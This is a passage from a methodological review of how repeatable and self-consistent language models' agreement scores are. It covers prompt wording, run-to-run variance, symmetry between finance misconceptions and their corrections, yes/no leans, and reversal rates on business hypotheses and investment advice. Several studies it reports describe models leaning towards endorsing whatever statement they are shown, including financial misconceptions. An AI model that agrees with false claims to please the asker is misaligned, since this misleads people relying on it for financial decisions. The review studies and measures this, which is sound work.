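| 5 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

With these numbers, five calls that each use a different wording give a better estimate than 100 calls that all use the same one. This is also why Lin warns against analysing 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

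Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, does a larger version of this calculation that also treats the choice of model as a source of error. In the example, three models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Runs with the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. These ratings are artificial, so they illustrate the method but do not show how much wording matters in practice. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes the same kind of calculation to decide whether an audit of the brands that models recommend needs more runs or more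 models.

In real data, the importance of wording varies widely:

- Messing analysed a safety test in which three models judged 141 replies. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall result, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. In a test of a single model, that part would simply be an effect of wording.
- Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were and repeated runs 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. Some of the prompts added an example or a creative persona, however, so they differed in more than wording.
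- Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the share of questions that switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

Ross and colleagues do not mention trying other wordings, so their test cannot show whether GPT-4o would have taken the same side if they had worded the question differently. Leaving out such sources of variation can greatly understate the uncertainty. In Messing's safety and political applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and wording were 53% to 70% too small.

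### Steady averages from unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that a model's average can be dependable even when its single answers are not. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1, sending one item per request and asking for a single number. A few items happened to appear twice, so the answers could be compared.

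Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, giving 139 usable pairs of answers across the models. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the pairs and had a correlation of 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these 35 items, and the averages from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.915.

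Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, an average of 35 answers has 1/35 of the error variance of a single answer. However, the two correlations come from different sets of items, and the first is based on only three. The prompts for the 35 items also differed, since each questionnaire had its own instructions, so the 0.915 reflects some variation in wording as well as variation between runs.

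The 70.5% would also mean something different on another scale. The three repeated items came from anxiety questionnaires with four possible answers, where two answers often match by chance. On a scale from -100 to +100, a model could answer +60 and then +65, which is not an exact match but is hardly a change of position. The reversal rate is a better measure on that scale.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found even steadier averages, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs for every trait it measured, which shows that the models keep their positions relative to one another. A developer could use an average over many misconceptions to choose between two models, but someone who asks about dividend stocks gets one answer about one misconception. The correlation of 0.55 is closer to that situation.

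### A protocol

The steps below adapt advice from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) to the 20 statements of the finance test.

1. Write a prompt that contains the statement and the scale and asks for the number alone. Test prompts that allow reasoning separately.
2. Write six versions of the prompt that mean the same, for example by changing the order in which it describes the two ends of the scale. Kishore recommends six to ten versions and a check by two experts. Leave words such as "always" in the statement alone, because "real estate is usually a safe investment" is a different claim.
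3. Choose a dated model version in the developer interface, and record it with the date, the temperature and any other settings. Send each prompt in a new conversation, in shuffled order. Make sure that no software in between returns stored replies to repeated prompts. Lin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not do this themselves, but a researcher's own tools might.
4. Run each version four times as a pilot. This takes 24 calls per statement, or 480 in total.
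5. Estimate V(run) for each statement by averaging the variances within its six versions. Then take the variance of the six averages and subtract V(run)/4 to get V(wording). If V(run) is 1,600 and the averages have a variance of 1,025, V(wording) is 625, a standard deviation of 25. Treat a negative result as zero. The estimate will be rough: with four wordings, Kishore's 95% interval for a similar quantity ran from 0.016 to 0.996.
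6. Decide how precise the averages must be. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or stopping once the 95% interval is narrow enough, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. The equivalent here is ±10 points, which takes about 64 runs of one wording if the standard deviation is 40. An interval of ±20 takes 18. Set a minimum of 20 runs, or a few identical answers at the start could end the test immediately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs when it combined a model's repeated verdicts, although estimating a rare reversal takes more.
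7. Use the standard error formula to divide the calls between wordings and runs. If V(wording) is 625, even unlimited runs of ten wordings leave an interval of about ±18 for wordings in general. A narrower interval requires more wordings, or a claim limited to the ten tested.
8. Publish every score. For each statement, report the average and its interval, the standard deviation, the numbers of positive, negative and zero scores, and the reversal rate within each wording. State what any error bars represent, and give the number of runs next to any figure for unanimity. Repeat part of the test a week later to see whether the provider has changed the model.

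## How symmetric the scores for a correct statement and its misconception should be

The measures in the previous section treat each statement separately. Ross and colleagues also compared the two statements in each pair and treated asymmetry around zero as a sign of inconsistency. By this standard, a model that gives "Real estate is always a safe investment" a score of -80 should give the matching correct statement +80. The rules of probability require this symmetry for some pairs, but for others a perfectly consistent model can give asymmetric scores.

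### When the two scores should add up to zero

Suppose a model's score expresses the probability p that a statement is true. A certain falsehood gets -100, an even chance gets 0 and a certain truth gets +100:

score = 200p - 100

If p(C) is the probability of the correct statement and p(M) that of the misconception, adding the two scores gives the pair sum:

pair sum = 200 × [p(C) + p(M) - 1]

The pair sum is zero exactly when the two probabilities add up to one. This must happen if the statements are complements, meaning that one is true exactly when the other is false. In other pairs, both statements might be true, or both false. The two probabilities then add up to one, plus the probability that both are true, minus the probability that both are false. This gives a more general formula:

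pair sum = 200 × [p(both true) - p(both false)]

The statements "Active funds earn more than index funds" and "Active funds earn less than index funds" are both false if the two kinds of fund earn the same. A model that gives "more" a probability of 10%, "less" 70% and "the same" 20% should score the statements -80 and +40. The pair sum is -40, although the model's probabilities are consistent.

The pair sum can also be positive for good reason. "Some active funds beat the market" and "Most active funds fall behind the market" can both be true, and a model with full confidence in both should give each +100, for a pair sum of +200.

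A model that is certain the correct statement is true and the misconception is false gives them +100 and -100, whether or not the two statements are complements. Ross and colleagues' standard, strong agreement with one and equally strong disagreement with the other, therefore fits a model that is both right and certain. If the model is less certain, how symmetric its scores should be depends on how the pair is worded.

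### The finance pairs

Ross and colleagues do not print the ten correct statements they used in the GPT-4o test. The prompt for their corrective chatbot had a slot for "the opposite" of each misconception, and the correct statements may be those same opposites, but the paper does not say so.

The table lists four of the misconceptions, with their wording as far as it is known. For each, it gives a complement and another correct-sounding statement that a researcher might have chosen instead. The second and third columns are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

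| Misconception | Complement | Another possible partner | Why the partner is not a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable | Some S&P 500 index funds are not interchangeable | S&P 500 funds differ in what they cost | Both are false if the funds cost the same but some follow the index less closely |
| Actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns | Actively managed funds do not tend to earn higher returns | Actively managed funds tend to earn lower returns | Both are false if returns are about equal |
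| It is better to invest in stocks that pay dividends | It is not better to invest in stocks that pay dividends | Dividends make no difference to an investor's return | Both are false if stocks that pay dividends do worse |
| Real estate is always a safe investment | Real estate is sometimes an unsafe investment | House prices can fall for several years | Both are true if "safe" refers to the very long run |

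Loose wording can also make both statements true. If "interchangeable" means that the funds hold the same shares, a model can agree that all S&P 500 funds are interchangeable and also that they differ in cost. Suppose it gives the statement about cost a probability of 100% and the misconception 30%, because of this charitable reading. It should then answer +100 and -40, a pair sum of +60.

Readers cannot construct the complements of some of the ten misconceptions from the paper. The appendix cuts off the statements about concentrating money in a few stocks and about picking the market's peaks and troughs before any claim appears. Another statement, which begins "When choosing between similar funds, pick the fund", is advice, so it is not true or false in the way that a statement about costs is.

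An asymmetric pair in the GPT-4o test is therefore clear evidence of inconsistency only if the two statements were complements. The positive scores for misconceptions are wrong regardless of how the statements were paired, because a misconception should always get a negative score.

### Scores as strength of endorsement

The derivation assumes that a score expresses a probability, but Ross and colleagues asked for a degree of agreement. A score of +30 might mean that a statement has a 65% chance of being true. It might also mean that the statement is partly true, that it holds for some investors, or that it is true but badly worded.

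For complements, the pair sum is zero even if the scores do not follow the exact formula, as long as a probability of 80% scores as far above zero as a probability of 20% scores below it. But a model may give less extreme scores when it agrees than when it disagrees. If it gives +70 to a statement it assigns a probability near 100% and -95 to the complement, the pair sum is -25 even though the two probabilities are consistent.

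Statements that are partly true create a larger problem. A model might give "It is better to invest in stocks that pay dividends" +20 because dividends suit some investors, and "It is not better to invest in stocks that pay dividends" +40 because they do not suit most. These scores would be contradictory if they were probabilities, since two complements cannot be 60% and 70% likely. But if they are degrees of endorsement, they are a reasonable way to express that both statements have some merit.

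Ross and colleagues' prompts contain both kinds of scale. The chatbot that discussed a misconception without correcting it received the participant's rating on the scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The corrective chatbot received a rating "out of 100", on which 0 meant definitely false, 50 uncertain and 100 definitely true. A rating of 50 therefore means moderate agreement on the first scale and uncertainty on the second.

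A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a probability and defining it. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) told their models that 0 meant certainly false, 0.5 maximally uncertain and 1 certainly true. They also ruled out other readings of the score, such as the model's confidence in its own reply.

### The pair sum and the half-difference

The pair sum does not show which side the model takes. The half-difference does, because it is half of the correct statement's score minus the misconception's score. Together, the two numbers contain all the information in the original scores:

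correct statement's score = half-difference + pair sum / 2

misconception's score = -half-difference + pair sum / 2

For complements, the half-difference is the model's position on the matter, and half the pair sum is a shift that raises or lowers both scores regardless of what the statements claim. (All the scores in the next table are invented.)

| Correct statement | Misconception | Pair sum | Half-difference | Position |
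|---|---|---|---|---|
| +80 | -80 | 0 | +80 | Firmly on the correct side |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| -80 | +80 | 0 | -80 | Firmly on the wrong side |
| +90 | +30 | +120 | +30 | Mildly correct, but agrees with both |
| -10 | -90 | -100 | +40 | Mildly correct, but disagrees with both |

The first three rows are equally symmetric, although only the first model would be useful to an investor. Imel and Qi make the same point about probabilities, noting that a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent but uninformative. Checking symmetry can therefore reveal that two answers contradict each other, but not whether either is right.

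The fourth row may explain the GPT-4o result. If GPT-4o gave the correct statements clearly higher scores than the misconceptions, it might have been able to identify the right answer but leaned towards agreeing with whatever it was shown. If the two scores were close, or the misconception's was higher, the problem would be one of knowledge or judgment. Ross and colleagues' chart contains the averages needed to distinguish these cases, but their text does not discuss the difference.

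A good half-difference doesn't much help someone who asks about only one statement. The model in the fourth row agrees more with the correct statement than with the misconception, but it still agrees with the misconception when asked about it. A developer could remove the shift by querying both statements and using the half-difference, and one of the repairs discussed later is based on this idea.

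Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, use the same decomposition for yes/no questions about moral stories. They ask whether an act was wrong and, separately, whether it was right. They reverse one of the two results so that both point in the same direction, then take the average as the model's judgment. Half the difference between the aligned results is what they call keying bias, a preference for "yes" or "no" regardless of whether the question says "wrong" or "right".

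### Averages and single answers

Run-to-run variation can make the averages asymmetric even if most individual answers mirror each other. Suppose a model gives a correct statement +90 in every run, and gives the misconception -90 in 80% of runs and +50 in the other 20%. The misconception's average is 0.8 × (-90) + 0.2 × 50 = -62, so the averages sum to +28, although individual pairs of answers sum to 0 in 80% of runs and to +140 in the other 20%, when the model agrees with both statements.

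If the correct statement were just as unstable and dropped to -50 in 20% of runs, its average would be +62 and the pair sum would return to zero. The less reliable model would look more symmetric. This can easily happen on a scale with fixed ends, because a score close to -100 or +100 has little room to move except towards the middle. If both statements are equally noisy, their averages move towards zero by the same amount and the pair sum does not change.

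The pair sum is also uncertain when there are only a few runs. In the example with a pair sum of +28, a test with five runs of each statement would give a sum of 0 in 33% of cases, +28 in 41% and at least +56 in 26%. If the scores for both statements have a standard deviation of 40, five runs of each give a 95% interval of about ±58 points for the pair sum and ±29 points for the half-difference. Narrowing the pair sum's interval to ±10 points would take about 125 runs of each statement.

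Averages can also be symmetric when single answers are not. In an example from Imel and Qi, a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability to each of two complementary claims. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to one, but two separate answers add up to one only half the time. They add up to 0.4 in a quarter of cases and to 1.6 in another quarter, so their sum is off by 0.3 on average. As agreement scores, 0.2 and 0.8 are -60 and +60. Both scores average zero, which is symmetric, but in a quarter of cases the model clearly agrees with both statements.

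Imel and Qi also prove that the asymmetry of the averages cannot exceed the average asymmetry of single answers, however the answers are paired, so averaging can hide contradictions but not create them. A test of symmetry should therefore report both figures. The averages show whether the model has a persistent bias, and the single answers show how often two people asking about opposite statements would get incompatible answers.

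### How far real models depart from symmetry

Imel and Qi (October 2026) tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model played a participant in a simulated group. It received a claim, the participant's current probability that the claim was true, the probabilities reported by other members and sometimes evidence, and then stated a new probability. In a separate request, the researchers replaced the claim with its complement and every probability p with 1 - p. The information was the same, so the two answers should have added up to one.

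Across 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, Qwen's two answers added up to 1.18 on average when it was shown no evidence, a pair sum of +37. When it was shown the original evidence again, the average fell to 0.89, a pair sum of -23. Whether the answers added up to more or less than 1 therefore depended on what else was in the prompt.

They also gave Qwen 48 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. The evidence supported half of the claims and refuted the other half.

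| Claims | Average sum of the two probabilities | As a pair sum | Average distance from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1.35 | +70 | 0.36 |
| Refuted | 1.02 | +5 | 0.29 |
| All | 1.19 | +37 | 0.33 |

The refuted claims look almost symmetric on average, but the typical pair had a sum 0.29 away from one. Some pairs added up to much more than one and others to much less, so the differences cancelled out. An average pair sum over ten finance misconceptions could hide large asymmetries in the same way. However, Imel and Qi wrote the negated claims themselves, and some differ from the originals in tense or in how definite they are, so not all pairs are exact complements.

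To rule that out, they built 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a box that holds either a red token or a blue one. All three models still gave answers that did not add up to one. To check whether the models were just sensitive to wording, they also paraphrased each claim. Switching to the complement caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as paraphrasing did.

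When the models were given evidence that settled the matter, the two scores added up to exactly one, as the test requires, in 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs and 210 of Llama's. The failures were concentrated in some of the questions, as were the changing verdicts in the grading studies.

The researchers then repeated requests from six of the situations 80 times each at a temperature of 0.2. If the discrepancy came from chance, averaging the answers should have removed most of it. For Llama with evidence, averaging only reduced it from 0.184 to 0.168. Qwen with evidence gave the same answer in all 80 runs of each request, so chance played no part. In these models, most of the asymmetry is a stable response to the wording.

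These three models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and every request included other people's opinions. Studies of larger models suggest the same problem, although its size varies enormously. Several use the Dutch book, a concept from betting theory that means a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two events will occur and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. That person should be willing to pay 0.60 and 0.50 for two tickets that each pay 1 if their event occurs. The tickets cost 1.10 together and pay exactly 1, so the person is certain to lose 0.10. As agreement scores, these probabilities would be +20 and 0, which look harmless.

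Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this test to finance in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall inside or outside a given range. They asked about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. They then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability.

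The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, had an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, so its probabilities needed to move by only about 0.2 percentage points. Those of the least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, needed to move by about 20 percentage points, which would be 40 points on the agreement scale. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

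Andrews and Sarkar found, like Imel and Qi, that repeating the question helped little. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five passes, so averaging had almost no randomness to remove.

Small additions to the prompt had a larger effect. GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, or just said they felt optimistic about the stock. Some additions increased the inconsistency tenfold. Agreement scores may therefore be more symmetric with a bare prompt than when people include their own views.

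Models also give much more consistent answers when they see both questions together. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in the same query made its probabilities more consistent, and asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, three models' answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every rule and model. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30.

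A correct statement and its misconception need to be scored in separate calls. If both are in one prompt, the scores may be symmetric because the model adjusts its second answer to fit the first. A researcher would learn little from such scores about the answers separate users get, since a user usually asks about one statement and never sees the other.

### Leaning towards "yes" or towards "no"

Most of the pair sums above were positive, which suggests that models lean towards accepting a statement. Models that judge business hypotheses also lean towards "true", as the next section describes. People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. But Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that language models are biased towards the word "no" in English.

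Braun asked GPT-4o and four open models for one-word answers to questions about passages from legal documents, such as whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral version asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, all five models rejected the first label more often when they had to say "yes" or "no" than when they chose between two labels. GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times out of 3,394, but answered "no" to the direct question 2,145 times. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

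The argument for a bias towards the word "no" itself depends on the question "Do you disagree?", to which "no" means that the model accepts the first label. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times. The matching answer in the neutral version is the first label, which GPT-4o chose 2,129 times. By that comparison, it said "no" less often than expected, as did the other four models. Braun instead compares the 1,476 answers with the 1,265 times GPT-4o chose the second label, and so counts them as an increase.

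The table below gives a rough version of the pair sum for the English questions, calculated from Braun's published counts. If the models were consistent, the shares of "yes" answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" would add up to about 100%.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
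| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |

On this measure, the four open models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no lean. In every version, the models rejected the first label more often than in the neutral question, possibly because the neutral question always listed that label first, which may have made the models choose it too often there. The counts are totals, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Even so, they give little support to the idea that GPT-4o prefers the word "no".

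Huang and colleagues (October 2026) provide better evidence for a lean towards "no". They asked each question in both wordings, "right" and "wrong", and tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in six languages. When the models had to begin with "yes" or "no", they leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The average keying bias was -0.11, equivalent to a pair sum of -44 if "yes" counts as +100 and "no" as -100. But part of the lean may be legitimate, because a model can consistently answer "no" to both questions if it considers an act morally neutral.

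The form of the answer may explain why some studies find a lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found both leans in the same model. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 160 texts that each had one of three labels, and asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. When they read the probability of "yes" from the first token of the reply, the two probabilities added up to 0.74 on average. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, they added up to 1.05. These totals correspond to pair sums of -53 and +11 for the same questions.

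An agreement score is a written number, so it is closer to the second method. The lean towards "no" in one-word answers is therefore a poor guide to the finance test. This also fits Imel and Qi's mostly positive sums, which came from written numbers too. The written probabilities in Li and colleagues' test were also more consistent overall, missing the correct sum by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.29 for the first-token probabilities.

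Li and colleagues also checked how much of the asymmetry could come from chance. They asked Jev, the classifier from the grading study, every question twice and used the differences between its answers to estimate how far an otherwise perfectly consistent system with the same run-to-run variation would miss the correct sum. Jev missed it by 0.064, about five times that estimate.

### Questions that contain a negation

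The simplest way to make a complement is to add "not", but the word can affect a model's scores apart from changing the meaning. Imel and Qi compared complements such as "the token is blue" with explicit negations such as "the token is not red". The negations made the discrepancy larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma. Difficulty with "not" can therefore add to the asymmetry, but it cannot explain the asymmetry in general.

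Putting the negation in the question instead of the statement makes "yes" and "no" ambiguous, because an English speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either word. Huang and colleagues had models start with one of these words and then complete the sentence, to check whether the two matched. The opening word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The judgments expressed in the full sentences hardly changed, so recording only the first word would have shown false reversals.

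The wording of a negated question also affects models' answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. They asked each question in one positive and several negated forms. "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" have the same literal meaning, but accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between such forms.

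Many of these models also strongly favoured one answer, some "yes" and others "no". So that a model could not score well just by favouring one answer, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" or on those whose correct answer was "no", whichever was lower. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

GPT-5 did much better in a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, which Li and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues both describe. Its probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly one. Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers and used a single fixed prompt. Hasan and colleagues asked for yes or no, varied the question and did not test GPT-5, so the difference could come from the model as well as the method.

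For the finance statements, a researcher could reduce these problems by always asking "How far do you agree with this statement?" and changing only the statement. "Real estate is sometimes an unsafe investment" works better than "Do you not agree that real estate is always a safe investment?" Testing a second version of the complement, such as "Real estate is not always a safe investment", would show whether the scores depend on the negation. If the two versions get similar scores but neither mirrors the score for the misconception, the word "not" is unlikely to be the cause of the asymmetry.

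## How often models reverse on factual, business and financial statements

Most published tests of repeated answers ask a model for a verdict, such as true or false, instead of a score from -100 to +100. They show how often a model reverses its verdict, but they cannot detect a change in how strongly it agrees, such as a drop from +60 to +20.

### 719 business hypotheses

The test most like the one by Ross and colleagues comes from marketing and management research. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access journal articles that had tested them. Each hypothesis was a general claim about cause and effect, such as that emotional advertising makes people more likely to buy. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and counted an answer as right if it matched the article's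 finding. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, in mid-2025.

| Ten answers to the same hypothesis | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the 719 hypotheses and reversed on the other 13.2%, or about 95. The 72.9% figure is lower because it counts only the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got right all ten times. The paper's abstract calls consistency poor because over a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer, but GPT-5 mini was consistent on about half of those, getting them wrong all ten times.

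Two people who each ask once would get opposite answers less often than that. If one of ten answers differs from the rest, 20% of the pairs of runs disagree, and if the answers split five to five, 56% do. The published distribution of correct answers implies a reversal rate between about 3% and 7% across all 719 hypotheses.

These figures may be too low. Ten runs often miss a rare contrary answer, so GPT-5 mini can probably reverse on more than 13% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues also do not say whether each prompt opened a new conversation. If not, the model could see its earlier answers and may have stuck to them.

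### The lean towards "true"

GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses the articles did not support. It called most of those true. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, with 76.5% overall and 13.6% on unsupported hypotheses.

Cicek and colleagues do not report how many hypotheses were unsupported, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. If u is the unsupported share and a is GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the supported hypotheses, then

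0.80 = (1 - u) × a + u × 0.164

Since a cannot exceed 1, u cannot exceed 0.20 / 0.836, or about 24%. Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore score at least 76%. GPT-5 mini scored at most four percentage points higher than such a person, and no higher if only a fifth of the hypotheses were unsupported.

This also changes the paper's chance-adjusted accuracy of 60%. Cicek and colleagues base it on Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

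kappa = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)

They assume that chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of (0.80 - 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. But the standard calculation bases chance agreement on how often each answer occurs. In the case most favourable to GPT-5 mini, 76% of the hypotheses were supported and it answered "true" 96% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.96 × 0.76 + 0.04 × 0.24, or about 0.74, and kappa is about 0.23.

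Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is strongly predisposed to confirm the statements it is given. That may be right, but their test cannot distinguish this predisposition from a reasonable judgment that each hypothesis is probably true. Researchers usually propose hypotheses they have reason to believe, and at least three quarters of the ones tested here were supported. A model that considered each one 70% likely would do best to answer "true" every time, because the prompt allowed no intermediate answers. Asking about the opposite of each hypothesis as well would have helped separate the two explanations.

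An unsupported hypothesis may still be true. Researchers usually call a hypothesis unsupported when their data show no statistically significant effect, but a small sample or a poor measure can miss a real effect. So some of the answers that Cicek and colleagues counted as wrong may be right. They acknowledge this problem and add that class exercises with known answers produced similar accuracy, though they give no figures. The finance misconceptions are better test material in this respect because expert evidence directly contradicts them.

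The models' tendency to answer "true" may explain why they scored lowest on moderation hypotheses, where the size of an effect depends on some condition. Cicek and colleagues take the low score as evidence that the models struggle with conditions. The models averaged 7.4 right answers out of ten on these hypotheses, compared with 8.2 on simple effects and 9.3 on mediation hypotheses, where one thing affects another through a third. However well it reasons, a model that nearly always answers "true" will score lowest on whichever type has the most unsupported hypotheses.

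### Finance and accounting tasks

Models repeat their answers much more reliably when given a text that contains the answer. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o five kinds of finance and accounting task. They ran each task 50 times over 50 days and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. For categorical outputs, they measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to many runs.

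| Task | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a sentence is about the future | Kappa above 0.93 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Kappa above 0.94 |
| Sorting statements by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee into several classes | Kappa of 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Predicting a company's earnings | Substantial variation in the weaker models, less in GPT-4o |
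| Writing summaries and answers | Very similar content, but lengths that varied by 8% to 15% on average |

In the first task, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini each classified over 92% of the sentences the same way in all 50 runs. Fifty matching answers are much stronger evidence of stability than ten, because they would be unlikely if a model gave a different answer more than 6% of the time. On the Federal Reserve statements, GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent than the newer GPT-4o-mini.

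Wang and Wang also compared the models with human experts who had labelled the tone of financial news. The models were more consistent in over half of the cases, and the experts in fewer than 9%. Even where the experts clearly disagreed, the models' runs agreed 97% to 98% of the time. However, this compares repeated runs of one model with labels from different people, who would be expected to differ more. A fairer comparison would have the same expert label the same news twice.

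Combining three to five runs made the results steadier still. Majority voting raised the average share of GPT-4o-mini's results in the most common class from about 82% to 91%. To test whether the remaining variation would mislead researchers, Wang and Wang simulated 10 million regressions using the lengths of the models' summaries. Over 97% of the conclusions about statistical significance were correct. This is reassuring for researchers who analyse thousands of documents, but an investor who reads one reply is still exposed to the variation.

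These tasks also differ from rating a misconception. A model can tell from a sentence's words whether it refers to the future, without any view about how markets work. To rate "Stocks that pay dividends are the better investment", it has no text to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. Predicting earnings also requires a judgment that the input does not settle, and those predictions were among the less stable results.

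### Financial advice

Newer models give fairly repeatable investment advice when they get exactly the same prompt. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) described real American households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's savings should be in stocks. The descriptions included age, education, income, wealth and the household's answer to a survey question about how much financial risk it would take. For 200 households, the researchers sent each prompt twice.

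Bakshi and colleagues were mainly interested in the variation that comes from people changing their own answers. The same survey respondents had answered the risk question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers therefore also ran each household's description with both answers, keeping everything else unchanged. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

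| Model | Same prompt twice | Risk answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

The differences in the first column are small even for the least consistent model. On a scale from -100 to +100, which is twice as wide, they would be 1.2 to 8.4 points, too small to change the sign of most scores. But they are averages, so the scores for a few households could have changed much more.

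Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the most consistent advice when queried repeatedly, and it also changed its advice the most when the risk answer changed. Both could happen because it bases its advice mainly on the risk answer, which would produce nearly the same advice whenever that answer is the same. When Bakshi and colleagues set the risk answer to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended no stocks to any of 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. A bare statement about dividends or index funds contains no such number, so agreement scores may not be as stable as this advice.

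The answer format probably helped too. Bakshi and colleagues asked for a single percentage, whereas Choukhmane and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write its advice as ordinary text and then used a second model to convert the text into amounts. Both steps can introduce random variation. Choukhmane and colleagues also measured how much the advice varied across reruns of the same prompt, and they cite work by Rumpf and colleagues finding substantial randomness in models' investment recommendations. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, each person receives new advice at every age, so random differences partly cancel out over a lifetime.

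### Recent models on other judgments

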